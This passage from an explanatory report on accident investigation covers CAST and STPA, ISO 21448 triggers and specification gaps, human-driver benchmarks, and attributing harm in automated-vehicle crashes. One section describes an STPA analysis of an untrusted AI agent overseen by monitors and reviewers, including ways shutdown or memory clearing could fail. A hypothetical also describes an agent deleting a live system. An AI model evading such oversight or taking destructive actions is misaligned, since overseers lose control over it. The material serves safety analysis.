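Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP studies of the Sewol made a wider range of recommendations, at more levels of the system. In the 2017 version, they also found that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. None of these comparisons measured whether anyone was safer afterwards, so they don't show that a wider range of recommendations is more effective. After their 2021 test, Hulme and colleagues called for research to demonstrate that the methods work.

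Such research would be difficult because major accidents are rare, and an organisation that has just had one tends to change many things at once, as Uber did. This makes it hard to credit a later improvement to the method of analysis.

The closest thing to a result comes from Google, which tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's companion method to CAST for finding hazards before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and its engineers might have found the same defects another way. The case for CAST's recommendations still depends mainly on the argument that a change higher in the control structure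 guards against more kinds of accident. The robot's stop rule makes this plausible, since it works for dust as well as glare.

### Objections to systems methods

**A long list of causes doesn't show which to address first.** The Tempe analysis found fault with at least five controllers, and a manager with a limited budget could reasonably ask where to start. Hopkins repeats the usual advice to concentrate on causes that someone can control. This excludes few of the causes in the Tempe analysis, since someone could control nearly all of them, and it doesn't rank the rest.

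A manager needs to rank remedies, which is easier than ranking causes. Warning Uber's operators as soon as the software detected an emergency would have been quick and probably cheap, however much the lack of a warning contributed to the crash. Leveson, Straker and Malmquist have proposed changing how accident reports state cause. One option would be to link each factor to a recommendation and to the person or organization that must carry it out. Readers would then know what order to do the work in, without the report having to name a main cause.

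**A CAST analysis can obscure who was responsible.** *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what groups of AI agents do, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free. Courts, insurers and regulators need to know who was responsible and for how much, and CAST doesn't calculate shares. But analysts using CAST do assign each controller a duty and examine how that controller failed to carry it out, which is more specific than "systemic failings". The risk is greatest when a company analyses itself and labels a box "management" without recording who decided to remove the second crew member.

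Punishing many people doesn't guarantee understanding either. Kee, Jun and colleagues report in *A Systemic Analysis of South Korea Sewol Ferry Accident* that by October 2014 South Korean authorities had charged 399 people over the Sewol and imprisoned 154 of them. The researchers wanted a better balance between accountability and learning.

**Analysts find what their model leads them to look for.** One team in the European trial put this as "You find what you seek". Analysts using CAST look for inadequate control, and after an accident almost any control can seem inadequate. Dekker complains in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* that systems thinking is often still a search for broken parts, only further from the accident. Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining a cause is a social process and can never be completely free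 of bias.

If they are right, event chains have the same problem, so this is a reason to check whether each flaw that CAST turns up was a cause, rather than to prefer event chains. The drug test that Uber's operator never took, for example, was a real lapse in control but not a cause of the crash. Underwood advised treating systems methods as one part of an investigator's toolkit, because they may not suit every accident.

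### STPA and CAST for AI models

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers tend to confuse a model's test scores with the safety of the whole system around it, including the people and incentives. This makes systems methods appealing for AI, but the paper also warns that organisations can carry out risk management for its own sake, which could happen with STPA as easily as with a benchmark.

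Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical case in which an AI company uses an agent it doesn't fully trust for internal research, while monitoring software and human reviewers supervise it. The loss to avoid was a leak of confidential code. For each command in the control structure, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong duration. The analyst then works out how that could happen. For instance, staff might delay shutting down the agent because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist, or a command to clear the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nothing checks the result.

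Mylius found several factors that an earlier safety argument for the same case had not made explicit, but that argument was only a sketch and wasn't meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. The worked example follows just one of 18 hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the approach to ways people could lose control of AI systems, using an intelligence agency's surveillance system as its example.

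Both papers analyze harm that could happen, whereas CAST is a method for analyzing harm that has already happened. Walsh and Schulker's study of the model that selected patients for extra care shows that analysts can apply CAST to a predictive model. A full CAST analysis of an incident involving a language model or an AI agent is harder to find. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not have completed one, because their agreement excluded the company's safeguards and the agents' training. OpenAI's own account contains some of the material, such as the fact that its leaders didn't know in July how significant the warning signs from May were. A CAST analyst would mark that as missing feedback and ask why the warning hadn't reached them.

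Mylius notes that a company that has already done an STPA could begin a CAST investigation quickly, because both use the same map of the control structure. The map would show which people and programs could have stopped an agent, and what information each had. It would not explain why the agent took a harmful action, because it shows the agent as a single box. To learn that, investigators have to examine the agent's instructions and run experiments on the model.

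## Telling an environmental trigger from a specification gap

Investigators need a way to separate a condition outside the system from a gap in what somebody asked the system to do. Carmakers have terms for this in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with electrical and electronic faults and assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. But a car can do what its designers intended and still hurt someone, as the warehouse robot did.

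### Triggers and insufficiencies

In ISO's model, a triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a hazardous reaction by the system. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives glare, bad weather and unusual road users as examples. The condition has this effect because it activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness the system already had. ISO recognises two kinds:

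- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to the hazard. For example, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put that sign in the specification.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range or a computer's slow calculations.

Suppose a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for another car and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car on that occasion, and the insufficiency is the system's poor recognition.

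In this model, a trigger alone never fully explains an accident, because it causes harm only by activating an insufficiency. Low sun shines into cameras every afternoon without causing injuries, and the warehouse robot's missing stop rule caused no harm until sunlight came through the door.

This follows partly from ISO's definitions, which apply only when the system behaves hazardously. If a truck hits an automated car that is waiting at a red light, the car may have no insufficiency. The definitions are also so broad that an analyst could blame almost any collision on limited brakes, since no car can stop instantly. ISO therefore aims for the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which depends on what society accepts in a given context. An investigator still needs some measure of what to expect from the car.

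An insufficiency of specification is a specification gap, a phrase ISO itself uses in the road-sign example. A performance insufficiency may be either a specification gap or an implementation fault. It is an implementation fault if the specification called for a camera that detects people at 100 metres and the camera detects them only at 80. It is a specification gap if the specification called for 80 metres but the car needed 100 to stop. It is also a specification gap if no available camera could detect people at 100 metres, because the developer should then have limited the car to a lower speed.

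ISO also distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can be a trigger, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and causes it to miss a stop sign. In indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising the system, the driver doesn't cause its mistakes but can't correct them. By this reasoning, the operator's phone use in Tempe did not trigger the software's error. If the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, however, the system's inability to detect it or limit its effects counts as a further insufficiency.

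### Six questions for the investigator

An investigator can turn these definitions into six questions:

1. Was the condition inside the system's declared operational design domain?
2. If it was outside, could the system detect this and stop safely?
3. Was the condition reasonably foreseeable?
4. Was there a requirement for what the system should do?
5. Did the system meet it?
6. Who could have changed the outcome?

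An operational design domain can cover place, time of day, weather, type of road, traffic and speed. ISO also includes the system's own state, such as its computing and sensing capabilities. Only a fully automated car, at level 5 on the industry's scale, has an unlimited domain. Draft UN rules would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The investigator should get the version that applied on the day of the accident, because a company can narrow the domain afterwards. It makes sense to treat a condition as inside the domain if the developer's declaration doesn't exclude it, since the developer chose the wording.

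Showing that a condition was outside the domain doesn't settle whether the cause was an environmental trigger or a specification gap. Otherwise a company could write "dry weather only" in the manual of a car that can't detect rain, and blame every wet-weather crash on the owner. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a definition of safety has to cover enforcement of the domain. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, a system that can't continue must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must perform a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as stopping.

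Answering the fourth and fifth questions requires the developer's documents as well as the logs. A requirement counts as a gap if the system met it but it was too weak to prevent the harm. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 has general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding specification insufficiencies. To look for gaps, the investigator can compare each safety constraint from a CAST analysis with the written requirements and check whether any requirement would have enforced it.

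The answer to the last question determines who should act and perhaps who should pay, but it doesn't change the type of cause. The robot's missing rule is still a specification gap even if the warehouse manager could have hung a blind.

| Condition | Requirement and behaviour | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain and foreseeable | Requirement missing, ambiguous or too weak | Specification gap, activated by an environmental trigger |
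| Inside the domain and foreseeable | Adequate requirement, which the system did not meet | Implementation fault, activated by an environmental trigger |
| Inside the domain and foreseeable | Adequate requirement, which the system met; a competent driver could not have prevented the harm either | Environment: physical surroundings or other people |
| Outside the domain | No requirement to detect this and stop safely | Specification gap |
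| Outside the domain | Requirement to stop safely, but the system carried on | Implementation fault |
| Outside the domain | System responded safely, but somebody overrode it in a way the developer could not reasonably have prevented | Environment: deployment |
| Not foreseeable, even in general terms | System met adequate requirements for responding to the unknown | Environment: whichever kind the condition belongs to |

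An incident can fit more than one row. The Tempe crash fits the first and possibly the second. The table doesn't show how to divide the harm between causes. Doing that takes measurements or further assumptions.

Attributing an incident to the environment takes more evidence than attributing it to a specification gap. The investigator has to show that the requirements were adequate and that the system met them, whereas a single missing requirement can establish a gap. This higher standard is reasonable when the developer holds the evidence, but it also makes it easy to find gaps everywhere.

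### The competent and careful driver

An investigator needs a standard of performance to decide whether a requirement was adequate. Under the version of UN Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023, an activated lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (UN, 2023). An annex uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

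The annex gives two models of this driver. In the first, the driver reacts once a vehicle has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, taking 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the two vehicles are closing at 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 9.6 metres in that time. In the second, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. If the simulated driver would still have crashed, the collision counts as unpreventable.

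The regulation also contains a formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision was more than:

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

At a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), this comes to 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres. If the other driver left only five metres, this duty wouldn't apply, though the system would still have to reduce the risk as far as it could. An investigator with the car's log can therefore use simple arithmetic to check a claim that "nobody could have avoided it".

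Pedestrians are prohibited from the roads on which these systems operate, but the regulation still requires a system travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing in front of it. The regulation treats other people's rule-breaking as foreseeable, which Uber's software design did not.

Showing that a human driver would also have crashed is only a partial defence. The annex acknowledges that a system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and the regulation requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid. Because an automated car has radar and doesn't get tired, it should probably do better than a careful human driver.

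The simulated driver may also be less capable than a real one. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) reports a test of both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers, and it crashed in three cases. Judged by that model, those three collisions would count as unpreventable, although the human drivers avoided them. However, the sample contained no real crashes, so the test could not show whether the models would have avoided crashes that real drivers did not.

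The UN has since extended the human comparison beyond lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules in June requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, instead of fixed test procedures. A proposed amendment to the UN's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, without presuming that any approach is better than another. Investigators will therefore need the safety case to find out what kind of human driver the manufacturer used for the comparison.

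### The edge-case defence

Developers often call a surprising accident an edge case, meaning a situation so unusual that nobody could reasonably have prepared for it. The driver models help to decide whether a collision was preventable, which is a separate question from whether it was foreseeable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) proposes a way to calculate both. Without such a calculation, an investigator can still test the edge-case defence in several ways.

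One way to tell an environmental trigger from a specification gap is to estimate how often the whole fleet would meet the condition. Suppose a condition occurs once in every five million kilometres. A person who drives 20,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in 250 years and could fairly call it a freak event. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would meet it about 20 times a year.

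How rare a condition seems also depends on how the investigator describes it, because almost any accident is unique if described in enough detail. A woman pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at a particular spot one March evening is a rare event, but it is not rare for people to cross away from a crosswalk. The investigator should describe the condition in the terms an engineer would use in a requirement.

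A requirement also doesn't have to name the exact condition, just as the warehouse robot's stop rule wouldn't have needed to mention the sun. Regulation 157 has a category of "unplanned" events that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen. Its examples include roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A developer can specify what the car should do when a truck loses its load without being able to predict which truck will.

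The defence is stronger when nobody could have prevented the harm. If a sinkhole opens directly under a moving car, it hardly matters that engineers could have foreseen holes in roads. A developer may also have openly accepted a small remaining risk. ISO allows a criterion such as one accident per given number of kilometres, and a company that meets it should still expect some accidents. One such accident doesn't prove the company was careless, although any insufficiency it exposes is still part of the cause.

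### Finding a gap behind every surprise

The opposite mistake is to infer a specification gap from the harm alone. After any accident, an analyst can write a requirement that would have prevented it. If that were enough to prove a specification gap, every accident would have one and the term would be useless. Hindsight bias also makes the requirement look more obvious than it was before the accident.

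An investigator can guard against this by checking the dates of the evidence. Earlier near-misses, customer complaints, another company's accident or a hazard list from the design stage can show that a condition was foreseeable, but only if they existed before the accident. If there are few records, the investigator can give the original design documents to engineers who don't know what happened and ask them to list the hazards. If none of them mentions the condition, even in general terms, the case for a specification gap is weak.

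The proposed requirement should also be one that a sensible developer would have adopted. A rule to brake hard for every uncertain detection might have saved Herzberg, but it could also cause rear-end collisions. Leaving out a requirement that would add more risk than it removes is not a specification gap.

ISO allows an insufficiency to be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. An investigator can therefore write that an insufficiency contributed to the accident and that nobody could reasonably have known about it. The developer still has to correct the insufficiency, which is known after the first accident.

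### When the specification is partly learned

With conventional software, an investigator can compare written requirements with the code. A learned system gets much of its behaviour from its training data and objective, and a language model also gets some from its prompts, so a specification gap can be in any of these.

Suppose a carmaker requires its software to detect pedestrians in all weathers, but the supplier trains it on images from dry days. The carmaker will call the result an implementation fault, because the written requirement was adequate. The supplier may reply that it used the images in the agreed data plan, and that the plan had a gap. Both may be right. ISO counts insufficiencies in derived requirements as insufficiencies of specification, even if the organisation doesn't call those requirements its specification, and a data plan is arguably a set of derived requirements.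 The investigator should state which document each finding refers to.

Training objectives and prompts can leave gaps too. A driving model rewarded for short journeys and not penalised for harsh braking will probably brake harshly. Telling an agent to "remove unused resources" is ambiguous if nobody has defined "unused". But no prompt can list everything, and a competent engineer doesn't need a warning against deleting a live system. Investigators can extend the careful-driver comparison to such cases by asking whether a careful engineer with the same prompt and permissions would have done the same as the agent. If not, the fault or gap is more likely to be in the agent's training or its developer's standing instructions than in the user's prompt. Unlike the driver models, however, this test has no agreed reaction times or thresholds.

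A further difficulty is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting values. In one set, the models detected eye disease equally well in photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

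This matters when deciding whether a system met its requirements. If the only requirement was a test score, a model that later causes harm and one that doesn't may both have met it. Under the but-for test, the random starting values might even count as a cause, since another set could have avoided the accident. But nobody can choose good values without a test that tells the two models apart, and the lack of such a test is the specification gap.

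Later work has made it easier to separate one model's quirks from the effects of its training process. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained in the same way from different random starting points, so researchers could check whether a finding held for all of them. An investigator could retrain a small model several times to make the same check, but this would usually cost too much for the largest models.

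Regulators now face a related problem with cars that use end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that these systems are hard to see into and their behaviour is hard to reproduce, which complicates root cause analysis after accidents. The NTSB could find the flaw in Uber's path prediction because the software had recorded each change in how it classified Herzberg. An end-to-end model might leave no such record. The UN's new rules will help somewhat, because they require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in use and store safety-relevant data. Monitoring can reveal differences between models that passed the same tests, though sometimes only after someone has been hurt.

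### A shuttle and a cloud of steam

An invented case shows how to use the questions together. A driverless shuttle carries patients and staff around a hospital site at up to 20 km/h. One January morning, a heating vent blows steam across the road, and the shuttle's learned software classifies the steam as a solid obstacle. The shuttle brakes as hard as it can, and a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist. The hospital blames the shuttle, but the manufacturer blames the steam.

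*Was the condition inside the declared domain?* The investigator treats it as inside. The manufacturer declared the shuttle fit for all roads on the site, in rain and light fog, at temperatures above −10°C. It was −3°C that morning, and the declaration doesn't mention steam.

*Could the shuttle detect that it was outside its domain and stop safely?* The manufacturer hadn't excluded steam from the domain, so this question doesn't apply. If it had, the answer would have been no, because the shuttle mistook the steam for a solid object.

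The investigator also has to decide whether the steam was foreseeable. The vent runs every cold morning, but the manufacturer surveyed the site in July. The shuttle's log contains 11 hard stops at the same place in December, in which nobody was hurt. These records predate the accident, so the investigator isn't relying on hindsight.

*Was there a requirement?* The shuttle had to brake for solid obstacles and make no more than one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres, averaged across the manufacturer's fleet. There was no requirement to tell steam from solid objects, or to slow gradually when an object was distant and its nature uncertain.

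*Did the shuttle meet its requirements?* It braked for what it had classified as an obstacle, and the fleet averaged one unnecessary stop per 1,400 kilometres. But the average did not reveal the problem at this vent. Engineers also replay the recording through the previous version of the software, which the manufacturer replaced in late November. That version slows down gently for the steam, but it had the same test score, so the test did not detect the difference.

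The hospital, the software supplier and the manufacturer could each have changed the outcome. The hospital could have redirected the vent, and the supplier could have added steam to its training data and tests. The manufacturer had the most opportunities and received the clearest warning. It could have surveyed the site in winter, required gentler braking or looked into the stops in December.

A careful bus driver would have slowed down for the steam without throwing anyone to the floor, so the injury was preventable. The investigator concludes that the steam was an environmental trigger that activated a specification gap in the requirements for braking and for testing the software. If the manufacturer had required the software to recognise steam and it had failed to do so, the investigator would have found an implementation fault instead. If a child had run out from behind a parked ambulance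 a few metres ahead, too late for any careful driver to brake more gently, braking just as hard would have been right. The passenger might still have broken the same wrist, but the investigator could then fairly blame the environment.

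## Measuring how much the environment contributed

The hospital and the shuttle's manufacturer might both accept that steam activated a specification gap, but still argue over whether the steam was 30 percent of the cause or 70. An insurer would like such a figure for splitting a claim. Measurements can show how many incidents each remedy would prevent, but when two causes produce harm jointly, there is no unique way to divide the harm between them.

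### The wet floor and the old specification

Suppose a company runs warehouse robots on floors that are sometimes wet. The old specification sets one stopping distance, which is too short on a wet floor. A corrected specification makes a robot slow down when its wheels start to slip. The company counts incidents per 10,000 hours of operation:

| | Corrected specification | Old specification |
|---|---|---|
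| Dry floor | 1 | 1 |
| Wet floor | 2 | 9 |

The rate rises from 1 with the best combination to 9 with the worst, so there are 8 extra incidents to explain. One analyst starts with the best combination and changes the floor from dry to wet first. The rate rises from 1 to 2, so she attributes 1 extra incident to the floor and the other 7 to the old specification. Her colleague changes the specification first, which makes no difference on a dry floor, so he attributes all 8 to the wet floor. Both calculations are correct, but the robots' manufacturer will prefer his because it attributes none of the extra incidents to the specification, and the building's owner will prefer hers because it attributes only 1 to the floor.

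The interaction term measures how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The wet floor alone adds 1 incident, the old specification alone adds none, and together they add 8, so the interaction is 8 − 1 − 0 = 7 incidents that need both causes.

An analyst who has to produce a split anyway can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among the players. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) describes it as an average over every order in which the players could join. Averaging what each cause adds in the two possible orders here gives the floor (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 of the extra incidents and the specification (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. Each share equals the cause's separate effect plus half of the interaction.

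The Shapley value is the only split that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, a factor that never changes anything gets nothing, and two factors that always contribute equally get equal shares. If the analyst adds two measures together, such as injuries and repair costs, each factor's share of the combined measure is the sum of its shares of the two. These conditions are reasonable for sharing a bill, but giving the robot and the floor half of their interaction each is a convention, because no fact about either makes half the right portion.

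Each factor's share also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the floor gets wet only when the roof leaks and nobody mops up. If the analyst counts the leak and the lack of mopping as two factors, the specification's share falls from 3.5 to about 2.3, and the leak and the lack of mopping get about 2.8 each, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. A manufacturer could therefore shrink its share by describing the environment in more detail.

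Someone deciding what to repair doesn't need the split. Starting from the worst combination, drying the floor would prevent 8 of the 9 incidents, and correcting the specification would prevent 7. These figures add up to more than 9 because both include the 7 joint incidents, which either repair would prevent. A report can give both figures as long as it states what each calculation holds constant.

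Getting all four rates is harder than doing the arithmetic. If the company corrects the specification in the same week that the landlord repairs the roof, it can compare only the best and worst combinations. Wet days may also be busy days, so some of the floor's apparent effect may come from the traffic.

### More fog, the same software

Engineers face a similar problem when a machine-learning model makes more mistakes in use than it did in testing. The inputs may have changed, so that more of them are cases the model tends to get wrong. Or the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed, so that the same input now has a different correct answer.

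Suppose a car's software misjudges 1 percent of objects in clear weather and 10 percent in fog. When autumn comes, fog rises from 10 percent of the car's driving to 40 percent. The total error changes like this:

- Summer: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
- Autumn: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

The error rate more than doubles, though the software is no worse than before in either kind of weather. Statistically, the whole rise of 2.7 percentage points comes from the changed inputs, here the physical surroundings. The manufacturer could truthfully attribute 100 percent of the increase to the weather.

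Attributing the rise to fog does not excuse the software's errors if fog was within the car's operational design domain. The calculation explains why the error rate rose, but it takes the 10 percent error rate in fog as given. The rise equals the increase in fog multiplied by the difference between the error rates with and without fog, or 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7 percentage points. If the software had misjudged only 2 percent of objects in fog, the same increase in fog would have added only 0.3 points. The calculation attributes the whole rise to the environment only because the software's error rates with and without fog were the same in both seasons.

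As with the shuttle, an average can hide the weakness. If the manufacturer required a total error below 2 percent, the car met that requirement in summer even though it misjudged one in ten objects in fog.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

In the fog example the analyst knows the error rate for each kind of weather. Real models often have dozens of inputs, and some cases appear only in the old data or only in the new. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two sets of data on the cases they share. They train a second model to guess which set a case came from, and give the most weight to cases that it can't place. They then divide the drop in performance into three parts:

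- more of the hard cases that were already common in training
- a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on the shared cases
- poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training

An investigator could use this division as a lead. If most of the drop comes from hard cases that were already common in training, the developer had evidence of the weakness before release, which is relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable.

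One of their tests used a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70 percent there but 61 percent in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and their method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs related to employment. When they added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

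People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so in a sense the inputs had changed. The difference looked like a changed relation because the model hadn't been given education as an input. In the same way, if the car's log doesn't record visibility, an analyst may conclude that similar images have become harder to interpret, when the cause is fog. An investigator should therefore check what the data left out before deciding whether the inputs or the relation changed.

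The division can also help in choosing a remedy. When Cai and colleagues trained the job model only on people aged 25 or under, its accuracy on the general population was 66 percent, and they used the method to trace the drop to cases missing from training. Retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73 percent. In another version, the training data included older people but had too many young ones. Giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent without new data.

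This method still has the order problem from the wet floor example. Cai and colleagues measure one part of the input change under the old relation and the other part under the new one, and they accept that the division between the parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

Later methods look for more detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts by separating changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It then searches for groups of people for whom the model has become much worse, and for the variables behind the change. An expert has to decide beforehand how large a group and how large a decline would matter, which makes it harder to choose a convenient group afterwards. *ShapShift* (2026) applies Shapley values to changes in a model's predictions across subgroups. It notes that earlier methods either depend on assumptions, such as causal ones,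 or divide the change only coarsely.

Sometimes the developer has replaced the model as well. *TRACE* (2026) covers cases where a developer retrains a model on new data and its performance on the old data changes. It sets an upper limit on the change in error by adding a penalty for the changed model, a penalty for the changed inputs, and two terms for how well each model generalises from its training sample. These terms help an engineer decide where to look first, but an insurer shouldn't read them as shares of the actual change.

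### Replaying a crash

All these methods need many cases, and an investigator often has one crash. Simulation offers a way to run that crash again with a single factor changed. (Resampling applies the same idea to the transcript of an AI agent.)

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, used such replays when test drivers still sat in its cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company took recordings up to the moment when a driver intervened, then simulated the next few seconds without the intervention. Everything before that moment is real, so these simulations can be much more realistic than invented scenarios.

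*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, applied the idea to past crashes between human road users. All four authors worked for Waymo. They started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then excluded crashes involving heavy vehicles, altered roads or roads outside the domain of Waymo's driving software, among others, which left 72. They put the software in place of one driver at a time and simulated the approach to the crash.

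In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person who had made the first surprising move, such as failing to yield. It never made that move, so none of these crashes happened. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, and in 16 it had to brake hard or swerve. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind regardless of what it did.

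For those 16, the researchers also simulated an unimpaired human who always has their eyes on the danger. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and the modelled human avoided 10. The six crashes that the modelled human did not avoid all involved another road user turning left across the car's path. In three of them, the modelled human had not begun to react before the impact.

The three collisions from behind are the best candidates for a purely environmental cause, because no response by the software would have prevented them. The software and the modelled human both failed to avoid four others. Whether to attribute those to the environment depends on how accurate the simulation was and whether the modelled human is the right standard.

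### The accuracy of the simulation

Scanlon and colleagues had much better records for some crashes than for others, but used only one reconstruction of each. They mostly left out vehicles that weren't involved in the crash, so a simulated car that swerved had few others to hit. They didn't simulate component failures either, but they did assume the software would run more slowly than normal, which put Waymo at a disadvantage.

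An investigator can start by simulating the crash with nothing changed. If the simulated car doesn't do roughly what the real one did, simulations with altered conditions deserve little trust. The investigator can then vary whatever the evidence leaves uncertain, as Volvo did with Herzberg's movements when it simulated the Tempe crash.

The simulated behaviour of other drivers can also decide the result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car braking suddenly in front of another. A pilot with a standard model of the following driver produced no collisions, because that model keeps very large gaps. Real drivers often follow more closely, so later simulations used a range of drivers from timid to aggressive. The pilot alone could have led someone to conclude that sudden braking is harmless.

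Regulators have begun to check simulations themselves. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex includes criteria for assessing the results of manufacturers' virtual tests.

### The comparison driver

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

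Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this kind of model covers only what happens once the child is visible. He thinks a careful driver would have allowed for children at school drop-off before seeing one run out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

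In the Chandler study, the modelled human started with the position and speed that Waymo's car had when the emergency began. Scanlon and colleagues state this, and it makes sense for comparing reactions, but the modelled human can therefore never do better by having slowed down earlier. In one of the Chandler crashes, the modelled human faced a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver had, because the real driver had been driving just below the speed limit and Waymo's software drove at the limit.

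A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter in Santa Monica. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph reduces it by 17² − 14² = 93. If a human had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, the impact speed would have been √(225 − 93), or about 11 mph, still well above that of Waymo's car. At an approach speed of 11 mph, the impact speed would have been √(121 − 93), or about 5 mph, roughly the same as that of Waymo's car. Both results are probably too high, since a slower car covers less ground before its driver reacts and so has more room to brake.

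Waymo may well be right that its car reacted faster, but whether the crash was avoidable depends on how slowly a careful driver would have passed those stopped cars. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a human driver. The company says it can also represent how people anticipate a risk and avoid getting into an emergency, which could answer much of Koopman's objection. The published tests cover less than this claim. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict, all between two vehicles. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit two of these, and it then closely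 matched people's reaction times in the third.

In one test, an oncoming car drifted across the road at an angle that left no obvious escape. Most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the modelled driver crashed in 82.3 percent of runs. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, its crash rate fell to 51.6 percent. So the claim that a human would have crashed too can depend on a setting that most readers of an accident report will never hear about. The investigator should ask for results across a range of settings, and for evidence that the chosen one reflects how real people drive.

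### Who holds the recordings

Anyone repeating Waymo's calculation for Santa Monica would need the car's sensor recordings, the software version it was running and the company's simulator. The NTSB can ask for these, and Waymo is a party to its investigation. Koopman expected NHTSA to see the video too, but doubted that the public would.

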